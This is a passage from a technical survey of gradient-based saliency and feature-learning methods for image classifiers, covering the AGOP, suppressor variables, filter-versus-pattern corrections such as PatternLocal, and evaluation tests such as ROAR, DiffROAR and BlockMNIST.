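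The AGOP is also related to the first layer's weights. If this layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, the network has the form f(x) = g(Wx), and the chain rule gives G = WᵀAW, where A is the AGOP of g with respect to the layer's outputs. Any input direction in the null space of W is therefore also in the null space of G. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for Feature Learning in Neural Networks and Backpropagation-Free Machine Learning Models*, propose a closer relation, the neural feature ansatz, in which training makes WᵀW approximately proportional to a power of the AGOP. They propose the same relation for later layers, using gradients with respect to each layer's input.

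A linear network with two layers, f(x) = aᵀWx, shows how such a relation can arise. If the weights start very small and training takes very small steps, WWᵀ stays nearly equal to aaᵀ. The gradient is Wᵀa at every input, so

G = WᵀaaᵀW = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)W = (WᵀW)²

and WᵀW is the square root of the AGOP. With one hidden unit, a = 2 and W = (2, 0), for example, the function is 4x₁. The top left entry is 4 in WᵀW and 16 in G, and all other entries are zero. For deep nonlinear networks the ansatz is an empirical regularity and not a theorem of this kind.

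Recursive Feature Machines, from the same paper, use the AGOP to learn features without a neural network. They build on kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The similarity depends on a squared distance (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), where M starts as the identity matrix, so all input coordinates count equally. After fitting the predictor, the algorithm computes the predictor's AGOP on the training data, uses it as the new M and fits the predictor again. It repeats this a few times and returns the predictor and M.

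In the x₁² example, suppose the first fit has already recovered the function. Replacing M with G reduces the squared distance between (1, 0) and (1, 5) from 25 to zero, since the points differ only in the irrelevant input x₂. The squared distance between (0, 0) and (1, 0) grows from 1 to 8/3. The predictor can now treat examples as similar even if they differ in x₂, which makes x₁² easier to learn from few examples.

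If a classifier responds to a cat's ears wherever they appear, averaging over an image dataset to get a single matrix spreads the ears' contribution over the entire image. Adding up the matrices for all the logits also mixes the classes. Using a single class's gradients avoids this mixing, but the result still describes what the class score is sensitive to across the dataset and may not apply to any particular image.

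### A perceptual distance from averaged sensitivity

The same average requires no labels if the outputs are features. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) uses it to measure how different two images look to people. The encoder, DINOv2-S, was trained on images without human judgements. It divides an image into patches and, after the first of its 12 blocks, represents each patch with 384 numbers. These early features respond to fine detail, but many image changes that alter them barely affect the encoder's final output.

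To find which changes in a patch's early features affect the final output, Saini and colleagues average JᵀJ over images and patches, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to those features. They estimate JᵀJ without computing J. If v is a random Gaussian vector of output weights, one backward pass gives g = Jᵀv, and the average of ggᵀ over many such vectors approximates JᵀJ. With eight random vectors for each of four crops from 100 unlabelled images, the computation took 35 seconds.

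JLD uses the 64 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which account for 76.5% of the total. The distance between two images is the root mean square difference between their early features along these directions. The full version also blurs the colour information beforehand and compares the final outputs.

Saini and colleagues compared the distances with human ratings of damaged images in four databases. The average rank correlation was 0.772 with either all 384 feature directions or 64 random ones. It was 0.851 with the 64 directions in which the features varied most, and 0.905 with the 64 directions from the Jacobian. The improvement therefore comes from selecting directions that affect the output, since 64 directions chosen randomly or by variance did worse. The complete version reached 0.926, compared with 0.915 for the best of the 15 existing measures.

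In one image, severe JPEG compression and colour noise changed the pixels by nearly the same amount, but people rated the compressed version 1.66 and the noisy one 4.47, where higher is better. The 64 selected directions retained 14.3% of the squared feature change caused by compression and 6.4% of that caused by noise, whereas they would retain 16.7% of a change in a random direction. The resulting distance was four times larger for the compressed image, in agreement with the ratings.

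Saini and colleagues did use human ratings to choose among 245 configurations of the measure. JLD also did less well on the output of image restoration and generation systems, with a correlation of 0.624 compared with 0.759 for DreamSim, which learned from human similarity judgements. Still, the comparison with random and high-variance directions is good evidence that averaged Jacobians can identify changes that people notice. It doesn't show whether those changes are related to class, since compression can visibly degrade a picture of a dog without changing its class.

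### Strong directions and class directions

The leading singular vector of a classifier's Jacobian can be useless for telling the classes apart. For example, if the Jacobian has rows (5, 1) and (5, −1), its leading input direction is (1, 0), with singular value 7.1, but moving along it raises both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The other singular direction, (0, 1), separates the classes, but its singular value is only 1.4. Subtracting the average row from each row before computing the singular vectors solves this problem, because it leaves the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). Even then, with many classes, moving along a singular vector usually raises some logits and lowers others, so the vector need not correspond to any one class.

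In *Neural Expansion*, the five strongest singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian often contained 80% to 95% of the loss gradient, but typically only 20% to 40% of the difference between two images. The share of the gradient is high partly because the chain rule multiplies each component of the gradient by the corresponding singular value, which favours the strong directions. The lower share for images suggests that much of the difference between them lies in directions to which the network responds less.

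The predicted class also stayed the same over longer distances along the weaker directions. In an MNIST network, the average distance to a class change along the singular vectors rose by about 60% between the first and the 50th epoch. This distance grew along the weak directions but shrank along the strong ones. The linear approximation held about three times as far along the weakest directions as along the strongest, so over long steps a Jacobian is least reliable in the directions where it predicts the largest effect.

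In image generators, the input directions that change the model's internal features most can leave the class unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models that generate images from a class label. They converted a photograph partway to noise, producing a noisy image from which the model would regenerate the photograph, and computed the Jacobian of the model's internal features with respect to that noisy image. Moving along the leading right singular vectors altered the picture but preserved the class. With tench, a fish that usually appears in ImageNet with the angler who caught it, the angler changed while the fish stayed almost the same.

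Xu and colleagues therefore treat these directions as irrelevant to the class and remove them. They replace the noisy image x with (I − VVᵀ)x, where the columns of V are the k leading right singular vectors, and use the model to generate a picture from the result. They choose k separately for each image, at the point where further singular values add little. The pictures tend to show a typical member of the class with less background, although a poor choice of k or of the stopping point can produce visible flaws.

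This result is a clear counterexample to the idea that strong directions must be class directions, but it does not show that the leading directions of an ordinary classifier are irrelevant to the class. The model receives the correct label throughout, and the label keeps steering the picture towards that class whatever happens to the noisy image. The formula for the ideal denoiser's Jacobian already implies that the leading directions preserve the class when the label is fixed. Xu and colleagues also show class preservation with example images but do not measure how often it holds.

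To test whether removing these directions isolates useful class information, Xu and colleagues used the generated pictures and the diffusion model's internal features to help train a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.6% on a test that gives objects random backgrounds, and from 15.6% to 21.9% under one standard adversarial attack. Much of the gain did not depend on the singular vectors. A control classifier, trained the same way with pictures generated with extra emphasis on the class label and no directions removed, reached 82.6% and 20.8%. Removing the leading directions therefore added about one percentage point in each test.

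The number of strong directions may be related to a different ability. Chung and Kim tested whether encoders represent which shape is in which position, an example of what psychologists call feature binding. Each trial used an image of two shapes side by side and four candidate images in other colours. Only one candidate had the same shapes in the same positions, so guessing would score 25%. The encoder's answer was the candidate whose embedding was most similar to the original image's.

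Across the 26 encoders, effective rank correlated at 0.69 with accuracy on this task, while measures of how evenly the embeddings spread out correlated at no more than 0.11. Barlow Twins and VICReg, whose training discourages redundant features, both had an effective rank of 28.8 and scored about 44%. A CLIP encoder with an effective rank of 20.8 scored 13.8%. The correlation was again 0.69 across 13 versions of CLIP in a test of matching natural images to captions.

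The main correlation depends heavily on the three best encoders, Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV. All three are ResNet-50 networks with high effective ranks, and without them the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.46. Of the 26 encoders, 21 scored below chance, meaning their embeddings tended to favour the wrong candidates, so much of the correlation reflects differences among encoders that fail the task. The effective rank estimate uses 32 directions, so it cannot exceed 32. Untrained networks averaged 30.9 on images of random noise, so their true effective ranks may be far higher.

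A high effective rank does not indicate a good classifier. ConvNeXt-Large, which was trained on class labels, had the lowest value in the study, 14.1. Chung and Kim attribute this to the training objective, which rewards sensitivity only in directions that distinguish the labelled classes and leaves the others largely unconstrained. This makes a low effective rank possible, but it does not explain why the response in the other directions shrinks during training, which must happen if untrained networks start near the maximum effective rank.

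## Why a class gradient need not show what carries the class

A class gradient can be exact and still give most of its weight to an input that carries no information about the class. Two linear examples show how this happens. In the first, the class probabilities do not depend on that input at all. In the second, they depend on it because the classifier must use it to remove noise from another input.

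### One function added to every logit

A classifier with two inputs and the logits x₁ and −x₁ has class gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Adding 10x₂ to both logits leaves the probabilities the same at every input, because softmax ignores any term that all the logits share. But the class gradients become (1, 10) and (−1, 10), so a saliency map for either class would mark x₂ as ten times as important as x₁. The cosine between the two gradients rises from −1 to 0.98, and only their difference stays the same, at (2, 0).

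*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding any function g(x) to every logit adds ∇g(x) to every class gradient but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. One can therefore make the class gradients look like almost anything without changing any classification.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, by adding ten times the summed activity at the top left position of the last pooling layer to every logit. They then made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of a class score with respect to a late layer to locate the relevant part of an image. The highlighted region moved to the top left corner in maps computed from logits, whether the class was a soccer ball,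 a maze or a dog, but maps computed from probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the loss does not depend on it.

Ordinary training partly protects against this. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so a step of plain gradient descent does not change the average of the last layer's weight rows, and weight decay shrinks that average. The part that all the logits share should therefore stay small compared with the rest. This argument does not hold exactly for optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that real gradients look orderly for another reason, which is that the logits also implicitly model how the images of each class are distributed.

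Tests of saliency maps can have the same weakness as the maps. A common test deletes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how far the class's logit falls. In the example, changing x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers both logits by 10, so x₂ would count as important in this test even though the class probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead. The Infidelity scores that Satkiewicz and colleagues used to compare gradients with pullbacks also depend on logit changes, so part of a map's score can come from predicting changes that all the classes share.

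### Differences and log-probabilities

Subtracting one class gradient from another removes the shared part. So does the gradient of a log-probability,

∇ log p_c = ∇f_c − Σₖ pₖ∇fₖ

which subtracts the average of all the class gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. At x₁ = 0 this is (1, 0) for class 1, with or without the added 10x₂.

Both repairs have drawbacks. A difference depends on which other class is chosen, and the inputs that separate a husky from a wolf are not those that separate it from a bus. The log-probability avoids this choice, but its gradient, like that of the probability, shrinks toward zero as the classifier becomes confident. In the example, its first entry is only about 0.0001 at x₁ = 5. Dividing the log-probability's gradient by 1 − p_c prevents this shrinking and gives the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), which is (2, 0) everywhere in this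 example.

Even a gradient without a shared part can be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradients of two losses can differ greatly when the losses do not. Such a gradient may be accurate only for tiny steps, as with the functions Günther and colleagues considered. The remedy is to check the range over which the linear model is accurate.

Checking the range does not help with the second example, where the model is linear everywhere and the logits share nothing. The gradient still gives full weight to an input unrelated to the class.

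### An input that only cancels noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, wrote for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and then read the weights as a map of the brain. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal s together with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

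x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and d is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3. The sign of x₁ alone gives the right class 63% of the time, while x₁ − x₂ equals s and always gives the right class. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), which are also the gradient of the classifier's score. The two weights are equally large, although x₂ alone predicts the class no better than chance.

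An input like x₂ is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the class by itself, but the model uses it to cancel noise in an input that does.

A suppressor can receive a larger weight than the input that carries the class. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two class averages differ only in x₁, and the noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. The optimal linear classifier gives twice as much weight to x₂ as to x₁. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum, so the weight on x₂ improves the classifier and doesn't indicate a poor fit.

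Photographs easily meet the conditions for this because neighbouring pixels are correlated. If two pixels have a correlation of 0.9 within each class, and the class changes only the first, the best linear weights are proportional to (1, −0.9).

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use nearly the same two-input example to ask what determines the direction of the weights. They call the part of the data that contains no information about the output the distractor, and the weights have to be at right angles to it. If the distractor reaches the second sensor at half strength, the best weights change from (1, −1) to (1, −2), although the signal has not moved. If the signal moves from the first sensor to the second and the distractor stays the same, the weights only change sign, to (−1, 1). A saliency map that shows absolute values would look the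 same before and after this move, so it could not reveal which sensor receives the signal.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that combines the inputs to estimate the signal, and a pattern is how much each input changes when the signal changes. The gradient of a linear model is a filter. In the two-sensor example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

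For a linear model with one output, one obtains the pattern a from the filter w by multiplying by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs and dividing by the variance of the output:

a = Σw / Var(wᵀx)

The signal has variance 1 and the disturbance variance 9, so Σ has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying Σ by the filter (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and dividing by the output variance, which is 1, leaves (1, 0) as the pattern. Its second entry is zero because x₂ is uncorrelated with the output. Haufe and colleagues prove that this pattern is the only one for which the remaining variation in the data is uncorrelated with the output. The filter and pattern are guaranteed to point the same way only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

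They tested the formula on simulated recordings from an 8 by 8 grid of sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. The signal and the distractor each appeared in two corners, one of which they shared. Across 100 simulated datasets, the correlation between the true pattern and the weights of logistic regression was between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on the penalty used in training. Multiplying the weights by the covariance raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. Every version of the classifier, including the one whose penalty favours zero weights, gave large weights to the corner that contained only the distractor.

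Real recordings of the brain's electrical rhythms allow a physical check, because a single source inside the head should produce a smooth distribution of voltage over the scalp. Fitting one source to each of five patterns gave correlations of at least 0.96, whereas the best correlation for the corresponding filters was 0.56.

However, the pattern can mislead too, because it can be large at pixels the model does not use. If a model uses only the first of two pixels with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, its filter is (1, 0) but its pattern is (1, 0.9), even though changing the second pixel would not affect the output. Haufe and colleagues also show that for a least-squares model the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the label, which one could compute from the data without training a model.

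### Patterns inside a deep network

A deep network has no single filter, but each unit is linear in its inputs before the ReLU, so Kindermans and colleagues estimated a pattern for every unit of VGG-16, using half of ImageNet's training images. For each unit, they removed the estimated signal from its inputs and measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. In the higher layers, removing the component along the unit's weights left almost as much information about the output as removing a random direction, while removing the pattern left much less. The patterns' success is unsurprising because the researchers derived them from this same criterion. The poor result for the weights is more informative because it suggests that, deep in a real network, much of a unit's weight vector serves to cancel distractors.

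PatternNet runs the usual backward pass with each unit's weights replaced by its pattern. A variant, PatternAttribution, uses the product of weight and pattern instead. In a test that replaced image patches with their average colour, starting with the most important, the predicted class's probability fell fastest under PatternAttribution with separate patterns for when a unit is active and when it is not. With a single pattern per unit, the patch ordering was worse than the one based on the weights, so the benefit depends on how one fits the patterns. The procedure also defines a unit's signal by that unit's own output and doesn't require the signal to carry information about the class.

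### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

Testing such corrections requires images in which one knows where the class information is. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built them from two shapes of four blocks each, a T and an L, placed on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right the other.
- In the multiplicative task, the shapes scale the background instead of adding to it.
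- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two agree.
- In the rigid task, the single shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) explain in *EXACT* that smoothing creates suppressors by correlating the noise around a shape with the noise underneath it. A network can then use pixels outside the shape to remove noise from those inside. In the original benchmark, popular explanation methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors, which don't use the network.

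### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the covariance correction to nonlinear classifiers by applying it around one input at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model w to the network around the input. This can be the gradient, or the result of LIME, a method that switches parts of the image off at random and fits weights to the changes in output.
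2. Weight the training examples by their closeness to the input.
3. Compute the output wᵀx of the linear model for these examples, and divide its weighted covariance with each input by its variance plus a small constant that stabilises the estimate.

The third step uses the linear model's output instead of the true label, because the covariance with the label would describe the task regardless of what the network had learned.

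The paper illustrates the method with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class is the sign of s₁s₂. A perfect classifier can compute (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x₃ has the largest entry. Multiplying this gradient by the data's covariance matrix gives (−1, 2, 0).

That exact zero comes from using the covariances of the whole dataset. PatternLocal weights examples by their closeness to the input, which changes the covariances. In a very small neighbourhood, the covariance is nearly the same in every direction, and the correction returns the gradient. In the two-sensor example with a Gaussian signal, x₂ has 90% of the weight of x₁ when the Gaussian neighbourhood has width 1, 50% at width 3, and about 8% at width 10. PatternLocal therefore needs a wide neighbourhood to remove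 most of a suppressor's weight, which makes it less local.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64 by 64 pixel versions of the linear, XOR and rigid tasks, each with 40,000 images, and explained networks that were at least 90% accurate. They scored each map by how far its importance would have to move to cover the true shape, and by the share of importance that fell outside it. PatternLocal beat LIME, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with smoothed noise, where two edge detectors did as well or better, helped by the shapes' sharp outlines.

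In a further XOR experiment, the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed stable, as one would expect if it removes suppressors. But PatternLocal also did better with purely independent noise, where there are no suppressors, so part of its advantage must have another source. One possible source is that it uses many training images, while the other methods use one. The comparison also favours PatternLocal because the researchers tuned its settings, including the neighbourhood width, by comparing maps with the known shapes, which a user with real data could not do.

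The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were weaker. The task was to distinguish round from irregular lesions, and PatternLocal and LIME worked on superpixels, small patches of similar pixels. The table gives the average distance score and the share of importance outside the lesions, first for complete maps and then for only the parts with importance above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). Lower values are better for both measures.

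| Method | Distance, complete map | Distance, above 0.9 | Outside lesions, complete map | Outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 93% | 80% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

On complete maps, PatternLocal did worse than the plain gradient and even the edge detector. On thresholded maps, it came closest to the lesions, but Integrated Gradients placed a larger share of its importance inside them, with large differences between images. Some of the importance PatternLocal placed outside the lesions may be due to its superpixels, which do not follow the lesions' outlines.

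The method also needs enough training data near the input and aligned images. A given pixel shows roughly the same anatomy in every patient's brain scan, but in holiday photographs it may show a dog's ear in one image and the sky in the next, so its covariance with the output means little.

### Suppressors and visible edges

It is hard to tell how many of the misplaced highlights in ordinary saliency maps are due to suppressors. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was informative about the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it could only act as a suppressor, which the network could use to subtract the watermark from the image beneath. The third had no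 watermark.

The networks did learn different things. Those trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on similar test images (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Yet all five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in every case, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. Conspicuous edges therefore influenced the explanations here much more than suppression did. The five methods included Integrated Gradients but not the plain class gradient. Several of them multiply a gradient by the pixel values, which by itself favours bright structures, so the finding may not apply to the gradient alone.

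### Whether the gradient is wrong

The gradient (1, −1) describes the two-sensor model accurately, and it is the right answer to the prediction question. If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the output changes from s to s + d and accuracy drops from 100% to 63%. An engineer deciding which sensors to maintain should look at the gradient, because the pattern (1, 0) would make the second sensor look dispensable.

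Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose that an explanation method should give an input importance only if the input is statistically associated with the target, and they argue that most uses of explanations assume this. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a doctor who sees a large weight on age may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. Similarly, a weight on sex in a hiring model does not show whether the model is exploiting a difference between men and women or removing the influence of sex from another input.

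They also object to tests that delete an input and treat the loss in accuracy as proof of the input's importance. Deleting a suppressor lowers accuracy, so a method scores better on these tests for highlighting it. The objection is fair if the test is meant to locate the class information, but the same test is appropriate for the prediction question.

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "uses an input". The model subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first, so editing the second reading changes the output, but a stronger heartbeat does not, because it raises both readings equally. Both results match the gradient, whose dot product is −1 with (0, 1) and zero with (1, 1). The mistake is to interpret each entry of the gradient separately, as if each input could vary alone, when the two vary together in the data.

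The XOR task exposes a problem with the proposed criterion too. Each shape in the task is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Applied to one input at a time, the criterion would rule out the shapes' pixels along with the suppressors, even though the benchmark counts the shapes as the correct answer. "Carries information about the class" can refer to information that an input has by itself or information that it adds to the others. In the two-sensor example, x₂ has none by itself but raises accuracy by 37 percentage points when added to x₁. Anyone testing the evidence question has to specify which meaning they are using.

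Neither side's argument addresses what a pattern's appearance reveals about the network, and that appearance can mislead. Multiplying by the covariance of natural images amplifies the directions in which images vary most, so even random weights would look smoother and more like a picture afterward. A pattern that resembles a dog is therefore weaker evidence that the network has learned what dogs look like than a raw gradient that resembles one equally well.

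## Tests of whether gradients mark the class evidence in images

A saliency map can trace an object perfectly without depending on anything the network has learned. Tests of whether gradients mark the class evidence therefore cannot rely on how a map looks.

### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputed its saliency maps. They randomized Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages from the last layer to the first. A map that stays the same throughout cannot show what the network learned. The plain class gradient changed, so it passed the test. Guided Backprop, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its map of a bird image stayed nearly the same however many layers were random.

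In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the values stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such networks classify new images no better than chance. The plain gradient again changed substantially, while Guided Backprop still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

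Edges can appear in the gradient of an untrained network, such as one that applies a single random 3 by 3 filter everywhere, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that multiply it at positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform patch, the ReLU is active at all nine positions around a pixel or at none, so the derivative is the same throughout the patch. Along an edge, it is active at only some of them, so the derivative differs and the edge is visible in the gradient.

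A gradient that passes these checks depends on the weights and the labels, but it could still mark the wrong pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images, so failing the checks is not conclusive either. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop passed as well as the plain gradient did.

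### Removing pixels and retraining

The deletion tests described earlier are more direct, but they remove pixels, and the network never saw such images in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the class information was still there. More than four fifths of the fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

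Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. The better the ranking, the further the new network's accuracy should fall.

The researchers checked the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which four carried the class. The other 12 shared noise with those four, so a model could use them as suppressor variables. The researchers ranked these 12 as the most important, which was the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the 12 without retraining the model, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

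In ROAR tests on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, deleting the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels. An edge detector ranked pixels as well as these methods or better.

Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, which gives the diagonal of the average gradient outer product over those copies. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead. Both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Ordinary SmoothGrad, in which gradients of opposite sign can cancel, did no better than a random ranking.

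Squaring a single gradient, without averaging, also raised its performance from below random to slightly above. Squaring cannot change a ranking by absolute size, so Hooker and colleagues probably ranked the plain gradients by signed value. Their most quoted result is therefore weaker evidence about the gradient's magnitude, which most saliency maps display.

### Assumption (A) and DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues tested the magnitude. Their assumption (A) is that input coordinates with a larger absolute derivative of the predicted class's logit matter more for the prediction. They compared the top of the ranking with the bottom:

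DiffROAR(k) = P(top k%) − P(bottom k%)

P is the test accuracy of a new network with the same architecture, trained on images that keep only the chosen coordinates and have zeros elsewhere. If training on the top 20% of coordinates gives 60% accuracy and training on the bottom 20% gives 50%, the score is +10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the coordinates with the smallest derivatives are more useful than those with the largest.

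The experiments used four datasets, and each score is an average over five runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers.

| Dataset | Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Positive at every k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
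| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | No better than random at most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below about k = 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative below about k = 40% | Positive |

Ordinary training did not break the assumption for the SVHN network. The convolutional networks did worse, though not uniformly. At k = 20%, DenseNet121 scored about −5 points with ordinary training, InceptionV3 about +2 and VGG11 about +1. With adversarial training, all three scored about +15. For InceptionV3 and VGG11 with ordinary training, "no better than random" is a fairer description than the paper's "grossly violate". Training against larger perturbations raised the scores on all four datasets.

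The pattern held under different retraining settings and for gradients of the loss. Without retraining, however, the ordinary fully connected networks satisfied the assumption as well as the robust ones did.

### Objections to retraining

The retrained network can learn from pixels that the original did not use, so the bottom-ranked pixels may be useful to it even if the original relied entirely on the top-ranked ones. Both research groups acknowledge this. Shah and colleagues reply that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. That is reasonable for networks trained on the same images, but less so for a network trained on only a tenth of each image. DiffROAR is therefore better evidence about where the data contain class information than about what the original network used.

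The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good ranking deletes the object, but a network can still be retrained to answer from the position of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. They did not test plain gradients, but a similar leak could explain why gradient rankings did worse than random ones in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

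They address this by filling each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. With a constant filling, the ranking of explanation methods obtained by deleting the most important pixels first was unrelated to the ranking obtained by deleting the least important first (a rank correlation of −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, which cut the computation by about 99%.

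*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids leaking class information through the mask by planting a trigger that makes the network predict a chosen class. Restoring pixels from the clean image then adds no information about that class, so almost none can leak through the mask.

DiffROAR fills the masked pixels with zeros, so the objection applies to it too. At k = 50% the two masks are exact complements and contain the same information, but at smaller k they may not. The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 all occur at k below 40%. Shah and colleagues got the same result on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the zeros with random noise, but this does not rule out a leak because a network can learn to distinguish noise from the original pixels.

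*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a masked image can reveal the label better than the whole image if the explanation was computed for the true class, but not if the explanation depends only on the image. Shah and colleagues used the predicted class, which the network computes from the image, so their masked images cannot contain more class information than the originals. The choice of which pixels to mask can still add class information to what the visible pixels contain.

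DiffROAR also scores sets of pixels, while assumption (A) is about single pixels. Ten neighbouring pixels on a dog's nose may together be less informative about the class than ten pixels scattered over the image, even if each nose pixel is more informative by itself. This could produce a negative score.

Ranking by magnitude discards the sign of the derivative. When Shah and colleagues instead ranked coordinates by the derivative multiplied by the sign of the input, an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored better for k below 50% than it had with magnitudes. It still scored worse than the robust networks.

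### BlockMNIST

These objections no longer hold if we know where the class information is. Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST so that this location is known. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, always contains the same square with two diagonals.

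Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks, a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network, highlighted the null block as well as the digit, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. The results were the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

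The researchers suspected that the gradient marks places where other images carry the digit, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the images with the digit always on top, and the ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit. This is strong evidence for feature leakage because the null block itself had not changed. They also ruled out noise left over from the random starting weights as the explanation, since the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before it and uncorrelated with them.

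Feature leakage differs from suppression, since the null block cancels no noise in the digit. The gradient also correctly reflects the effect of small changes, because drawing a faint piece of a digit in the null block would change the logits, as the digit appears there in other images. Shah and colleagues accept this reading, but point out that someone who uses the map to find the evidence in this particular image would wrongly conclude that the null block matters.

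### A proof for one hidden layer

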